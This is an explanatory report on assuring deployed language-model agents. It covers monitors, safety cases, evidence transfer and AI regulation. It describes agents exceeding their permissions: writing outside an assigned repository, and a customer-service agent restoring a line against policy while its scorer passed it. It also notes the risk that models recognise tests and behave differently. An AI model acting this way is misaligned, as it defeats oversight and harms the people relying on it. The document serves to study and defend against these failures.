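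Zhong and Zhu (2026), in *AI HARNESS*, add that a monitor needs enough information to distinguish situations that call for different responses, and the ability to carry out those responses. Suppose the coding agent's monitor can't tell whether a path is a link. Blocking every doubtful write is safe, but the agent may then never finish its work. Safety and task completion therefore need separate certificates.

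### Detecting a failed assumption

The company can use the same kind of monitor to check its evaluation record. It writes the record's assumptions as conditions on the environment and treats IDLE as an alarm, even though the agent has done nothing wrong.

| Assumption of the test | Sign that it has failed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The network is closed | Any successful outside connection | Stop the agent and check earlier runs |
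| One agent works at a time | A second agent opens the repository | Pause the second agent |
| No other program runs files from the repository | The machine starts such a program | Stop the agent and inspect the machine |
| New issues resemble the tested ones | The mix of types or lengths shifts | Test on a new sample |
| The model behaves as it did in the test | Blocked attempts become more common | Investigate and test again |

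A check for outside connections might have revealed the open network in Irregular's hacking exercises as soon as the first connection was made, long before anyone reviewed 141,006 runs.

The last row gives only indirect evidence. In the company's test, the file tools blocked an outside write in 4 of 300 runs. If they block outside writes in 15 of the next 300 runs, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the model or its inputs have probably changed. The company can then investigate before a write gets through the unchecked shell. But a steady number of blocked attempts doesn't prove that the model's other behaviour is unchanged.

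### Properties to enforce and properties to estimate

Software can enforce a rule if it can decide, before an action takes effect, whether the action would break the rule. It can do this for "no write outside this directory" but not for "no misleading advice", which requires someone to compare the advice with the facts and judge how a reader will understand it. Koomullil makes a similar distinction between checking a stated specification and checking whether an answer is correct in the real world.

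| Property | What software can do | Evidence for a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| No write outside the repository | Block the write | Checks of the rule, the blocking software and the machine |
| At most 200 steps | Stop the run | Checks of the counter |
| Tests run after the last edit | Remind the agent, and reject its work if it doesn't run them | A complete log |
| No security hole in a repair | Catch known patterns | Expert review of a random sample |
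| No misleading advice | Flag suspicious answers | Human judgement of a random sample |

For the last two rows, the company can only estimate a rate, and when failures are rare, the judge's errors soon outnumber them. Suppose 1% of the agent's explanations mislead employees, and a language model used as judge flags all of these but also 3% of the good ones. About three in four flagged explanations would be good. People can identify these errors by reading the flagged explanations, but they also have to read some unflagged ones, since a real judge will miss some misleading explanations.

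The company can sometimes enforce a property instead of estimating how often it holds. If the operating system blocked every outside write, including those from the shell, the protection would no longer depend on the model. As with the Airlock, the company could then change models without another 300 runs to measure how often the agent breaks the rule. It would still have to test the block and the quality of the new model's repairs.

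## Assurance cases, standards and law

An assurance case is a structured argument that uses evidence to support one claim about a system in a stated use. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. The evidence can include a rate from 300 runs, a set of matching hashes and a developer's safety report, each of which supports something different.

### AMLAS: safety cases for learned components

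*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for building a machine-learned component's safety case alongside the component. The method has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with a written part of the safety argument and the evidence for it.

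The method starts from the hazards of the whole system. In one example, a self-driving car's object detector must correctly locate pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away. Engineers turn this into a measurable requirement that the box the model draws around a pedestrian be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. They then collect data, train the model, verify it, install it and test the result. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked case for an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, reports that the full process produces 34 pieces of evidence.

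The top claim in AMLAS is that the component meets its share of the system's safety requirements in a defined environment. Descriptions of the system, the environment and the component form the context of the claim. AMLAS assumes that the engineers chose the right requirements and leaves the justification for that choice to the whole system's safety case. The component's share can be smaller if other software or a person would catch its errors, although people tend to trust automated output too readily.

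AMLAS is a poor fit for a foundation model because it requires the requirements to be set before the data and training stages. Hawkins and colleagues wrote it mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns one task from labelled examples before it goes into use. The model in the coding agent was finished before the company wrote any requirements, as with a safety element out of context. The company can define the scope, set requirements, and test the model's behaviour and the integration. It has to rely on the developer's documents for the data and training stages, or count what it doesn't know as doubt.

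### An assurance case for the coding agent

The company's top claim might be that, until 15 April 2027, fewer than 2% of the agent's runs on the live machine change a file outside the assigned repository. The context is the configuration in the evaluation record, with one agent running at a time and employees filing the issues. The limit is 2% because the 300 clean runs support an upper bound no lower than about 1.5%, after allowing for writes that the log might have missed.

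The claim needs five sub-claims, all of which have to be true:

| Sub-claim | Evidence from the model's developer | Evidence from the integrator | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate was below 2% in the tested configuration | None needed | 300 clean runs and 20 planted writes | A 5% risk that chance produced the result |
| The deployed agent is the tested one | A fixed model version, notice of changes, attestation if available | Hashes of the scaffold, prompt and tools; weekly comparison of answers | Small or rare changes to the rented model |
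| The live machine meets the test's assumptions | None | An inspection, and a monitor that stops the agent if an assumption fails | Conditions that nobody thought to list |
| New issues resemble the tested ones | None | Comparison of types and lengths | Differences that nobody measured |
| The model behaves in use as it did in the test | Studies of whether it recognises tests and then behaves differently | Runs in a close copy of the live machine | The model may recognise the copy as a test too |

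The developer contributes to only two of the five rows. A high refusal rate on harmful questions, the kind of result developers often publish, supports none of the rows directly, though it could help the company choose a model.

Nobody can reliably quantify the doubt in the last row. The company can either document that it accepts the risk or have the operating system block every outside write, which would make this sub-claim unnecessary.

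### Combining results of different strength

A company usually cares about more than one kind of failure. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) gives a rule for adding up limits on failure rates within one deployment. Suppose that, besides its 1.5% limit on one kind of failure, the company has a 1% limit on runs that put a password into a repair, each with 95% confidence. Then at most 2.5% of runs have either problem, with at least 90% confidence, even if the two kinds of failure aren't independent.

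Limits on the wrong kind of failure don't help. Let *V* be a rule violation, *F* a run that the benchmark's scorer fails, and *B* a violation in a run that the scorer passes. Then

*P*(*V*) ≤ *P*(*F*) + *P*(*B*)

A good benchmark score indicates that *P*(*F*) is small but leaves *P*(*B*) unknown. Even if the coding agent repaired 99% of issues, the company could not bound the probability of outside writes until it checked for them.

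Huang shows how large *B* can be, using 456 recorded runs of a customer-service agent for a telephone company. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and attempted each of 114 tasks four times. In one run, it read that a line's contract had ended and restored the line anyway, which the company's policy forbids. The run got full marks because the scorer required only that the agent hand the customer over to a person at the end. The rule applied in 32 runs. The agent broke it in 30 of them, and the scorer passed 22 of those 30.

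The scorer marked 231 runs as failed. A program that checked the runs against the written rules raised the number with a known problem to 391. Checking whether the agent's own information supported its actions raised it to 401. For example, one agent read twice that a customer had data left, told the customer so, and then sold them a top-up. A monitor trained to predict failures flagged six more runs, for a total of 407. The other 49 runs may still have problems, since each method can detect only its own kind.

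Agreement between methods can also mislead. The monitor and the scorer both flagged 161 runs, while two independent methods with the same flag rates would both have flagged about 93. The monitor had learned from the scorer's verdicts, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. Likewise, if the model's developer and the company use the same language model as a judge, their matching results may both contain its errors.

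### Whether evidence may move between deployments

Huang uses a ledger in which each entry names a deployment, a requirement and a standard of proof. An exact claim covers every run under stated assumptions, a suite claim covers only a named set of test runs, and a risk claim puts a limit on the violation rate for a named distribution of tasks. The ledger lists each requirement as established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed.

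A deployment in the ledger consists of the model and its settings, the prompt, the policy documents, the tools, the permissions and the environment. Changing any of these creates a new deployment, and the ledger has no rule for transferring evidence from the old one.

In the telephone example, this strictness means that adding a gate leaves seven rules without evidence, even though the gate improves safety. The gate checks each call before it runs and would have blocked all 30 forbidden restorations, so the ledger counts the rule against them as established for the agent with the gate. The other seven rules passed in test runs without the gate. Those results don't carry over, because nobody has run the agent with the gate, and it might act differently after a refusal.

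Most of that evidence looks recoverable, because the gate would have done nothing in the other 426 runs. If the agent can't tell that the gate is there, those runs would have gone the same way with it, and only the 30 blocked runs need to be rerun from the point where the gate blocks them. Huang allows for this by writing in several places that evidence cannot move "without a transfer argument", but doesn't develop such arguments.

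Modular proposals take the opposite approach and attach conditions to individual results or components. Cho and Gupta's rule keeps an old result if its listed premises are still true. Zheng and colleagues, who write about vehicles and robots, want each learned component to have a contract that states conditions such as sensor quality and response time. If a condition failed, the component would report "unknown" or a degraded status. The contract would get a new version as the model, its data and its use change. Zheng and colleagues list combining evidence as an open research problem.

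For the coding agent, the two approaches lead to very different amounts of work:

| Change | Strict rule | Reuse with a transfer argument |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Repeat everything | Repeat the 300 runs, keep the separate tests of the file tools |
| New wording in the system prompt | Repeat everything | Repeat the 300 runs, keep the separate tests of the file tools |
| Higher step limit that the agent doesn't know about | Repeat everything | Continue the 19 runs that reached the old limit |
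| New gate that the agent can't detect | Repeat everything | Continue only the runs in which the gate would have blocked a call |

With one or two scaffold releases a week, the strict rule would require 300 to 600 runs a week, unless the company postponed updates and the security fixes in them. Reusing earlier results avoids most of these runs when a change is narrow. But someone has to trace the dependencies, and a missed dependency produces no warning, as in Cho and Gupta's backup example.

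The strict rule is the better default for evidence about the model's behaviour, because nobody can list everything the behaviour depends on. The rule wastes effort when applied to evidence about ordinary code, such as the file tools.

### What the developer and the integrator owe each other

The integrator often bears the consequences of a gap in the evidence. In the case of the Vietnamese bank whose agent missed two names on a sanctions list, Tuan and Sanyal note that the law makes the bank, not the vendor, liable for a missed match. Yet the developer holds much of the information that the bank would need about the model.

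Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that want to build the model into their own systems. The documentation must help these companies understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own legal duties. Annex XII sets the minimum content, which includes the intended tasks, the types of system the model can go into, how the model interacts with outside software, the input and output formats, and the technical means needed for integration.

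Annex XII has no separate entry for evaluation results or for the scaffolds that produced them. Annex XI requires evaluation results from developers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable models, but that documentation is for the authorities. Unless the developer publishes its test conditions and results, the company would have to obtain them by contract.

Article 25 assigns responsibility for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on such a system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. Component suppliers must agree in writing with the provider of a high-risk system on the information and technical access the provider needs. An internal coding agent would normally not count as high-risk, so the company could not rely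 on this article to get information from its suppliers.

Tuan and Sanyal say the Act requires a check called a conformity assessment for high-risk systems. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's purpose. Whether a modification is legally substantial can differ from whether it invalidates old evidence. For example, a weekly scaffold update that the assessment had planned for might not count as substantial, although it could change the failure rate.

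The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) comes closer to addressing the transfer problem. Signatories that develop models with systemic risk commit to elicitation that at least matches what realistic attackers could do, and to testing with scaffolds and tools like those they expect the model to be used with, based on the integrations they plan or know about. This should make their results more relevant to agents, but a developer can't reproduce a customer's private scaffold without knowing about it. These descriptions follow the versions of the Act and the Code adopted in 2024 and 2025, so a company that relies on either should check the consolidated text in force.

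### Guidance from NIST

Aircraft software, medical devices and cars have standards that require structured checks before use. Tuan and Sanyal wrote in June 2026 that no comparable standard existed for companies' AI agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been working on guidance that covers part of the gap.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft of AI 800-2 in January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. The draft's voluntary practices cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results, for both language models and agents. They can make a developer's or integrator's test more reliable, but benchmark conditions still differ greatly from those of a particular company's live system.

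A second draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), is more relevant to deployed agents. It proposes a four-stage method for organisations to design tests around their own goals and the system's effects in real use, and it explicitly includes agents. The comment period closed on 6 October 2026.

Other official work focuses more on models than on agents. NIST's report AI 800-3 uses 22 language models and three benchmarks to demonstrate a statistical method for measuring uncertainty. The first benchmark from a partnership between NIST's AI centre and Scale AI consists of 600 chemistry questions for models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) excludes agent evaluations because they raise further problems, such as scaffold design and test environment configuration.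 It refers readers to AI 800-2 and other documents for those.

### Audit laws in Illinois and California

Illinois passed the first US state law that makes large AI developers hire an independent auditor every year. The law, SB 315, covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start in 2028 at the earliest. A developer that fails to get an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

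The auditor examines whether the developer has met its duties under the law and whether its internal controls work. These duties include publishing and following a framework for catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build weapons of mass destruction. The auditor must explain every deviation, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report. The audit doesn't cover whether the model writes outside the repository when run in the company's scaffold, so a developer could pass even if its model does this regularly.

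SB 315 may still help integrators, because it requires developers to publish a transparency report before releasing a new or substantially modified model. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the report includes the model's intended uses and general restrictions. An integrator can compare these with its own plans before running any tests.

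California's governor signed two related bills on 9 September 2026. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how independent verification organisations can assess AI systems and models for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. Most California bills take effect on 1 January of the next year unless they set another date (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). SB 813 covers systems as well as models, so an assessment could in principle cover a deployed agent. Finding that the agent complies with state law would still be different from measuring its failure rate in one repository.

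| Instrument | Status | What it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XII | Law | The model and its documentation |
| EU AI Act, Article 25 | Law | High-risk systems and who is responsible for them |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | The model, tested in scaffolds like those expected in use |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary, draft of January 2026 | Benchmark tests of models and agents |
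| NIST AI 200-2 (TEVV-Athlon) | Draft of August 2026 | AI systems in use, including agents |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, audits from 2028 | The developer |
| California SB 813 | Law, signed in September 2026 | AI systems and models |
| California AB 1405 | Law, signed in September 2026 | The auditors |

### AIUC-1: a certificate for agents

Private certification applies more directly to agents. AIUC-1 is a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched publicly in July 2025. The standard covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society.

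For AIUC-1 certification, an auditor reviews the agent's production code, configuration and logs, according to Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation for the scheme. The agent must also be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts before it gets a certificate. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists third-party tests at least every three months for harmful outputs, such as dangerous advice or deception, and for outputs outside the agent's intended scope. The Cloud Security Alliance, which contributes to the standard, adds an annual review of operational, legal and technical controls.

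According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a vendor's guide, a certificate lasts 12 months, and the agent needs technical testing at least every three months to keep it. Because these deadlines follow the calendar, a scaffold with one or two stable releases a week could change 13 to 26 times between tests. A buyer should therefore ask which model version, scaffold, tools and data the audit covered, and whether changing any of them ends the certificate or triggers a new test.

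Even 3,000 clean prompts would support a limit of 0.1% only for the mix of prompts tested, and the company's issues are a different mix. Coverage is a problem for other certificates too. In Tuan and Sanyal's trial of their own proposed scheme, the test scenarios covered only 48.3% of the regulatory requirements.

Many of the organisations that describe AIUC-1 have a stake in it. Sensiba, which sells the audit, calls AIUC-1 the only certification that combines code review and testing in this way. Vendors can use a certificate to win customers. AIUC has several roles. It publishes the standard and, according to Schellman, another audit firm, first helps the client find gaps in its preparation. A press release reposted by KBEW 98 Country, *Schellman Becomes the First Accredited Auditor for AIUC-1*, adds that AIUC then carries out the technical evaluations and issues the certificate, while Schellman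 independently collects the audit evidence.

The same company therefore helps clients prepare and decides whether they pass, and has a commercial interest in issuing more certificates. It also has investor ties to the industry. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* names Ben Mann, a founder of Anthropic, among the investors in AIUC's first $15 million of funding. Insurance could offset the incentive to issue more certificates, since a company that insured the agents it certified would lose money when they failed.

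A buyer who sees only the certificate can't tell how strict the tests are, though nothing above shows that they are lenient. The test report would be much more useful than the certificate, provided it gives the exact configuration, the number of prompts in each category, the failures, and what the client changed before the final run.
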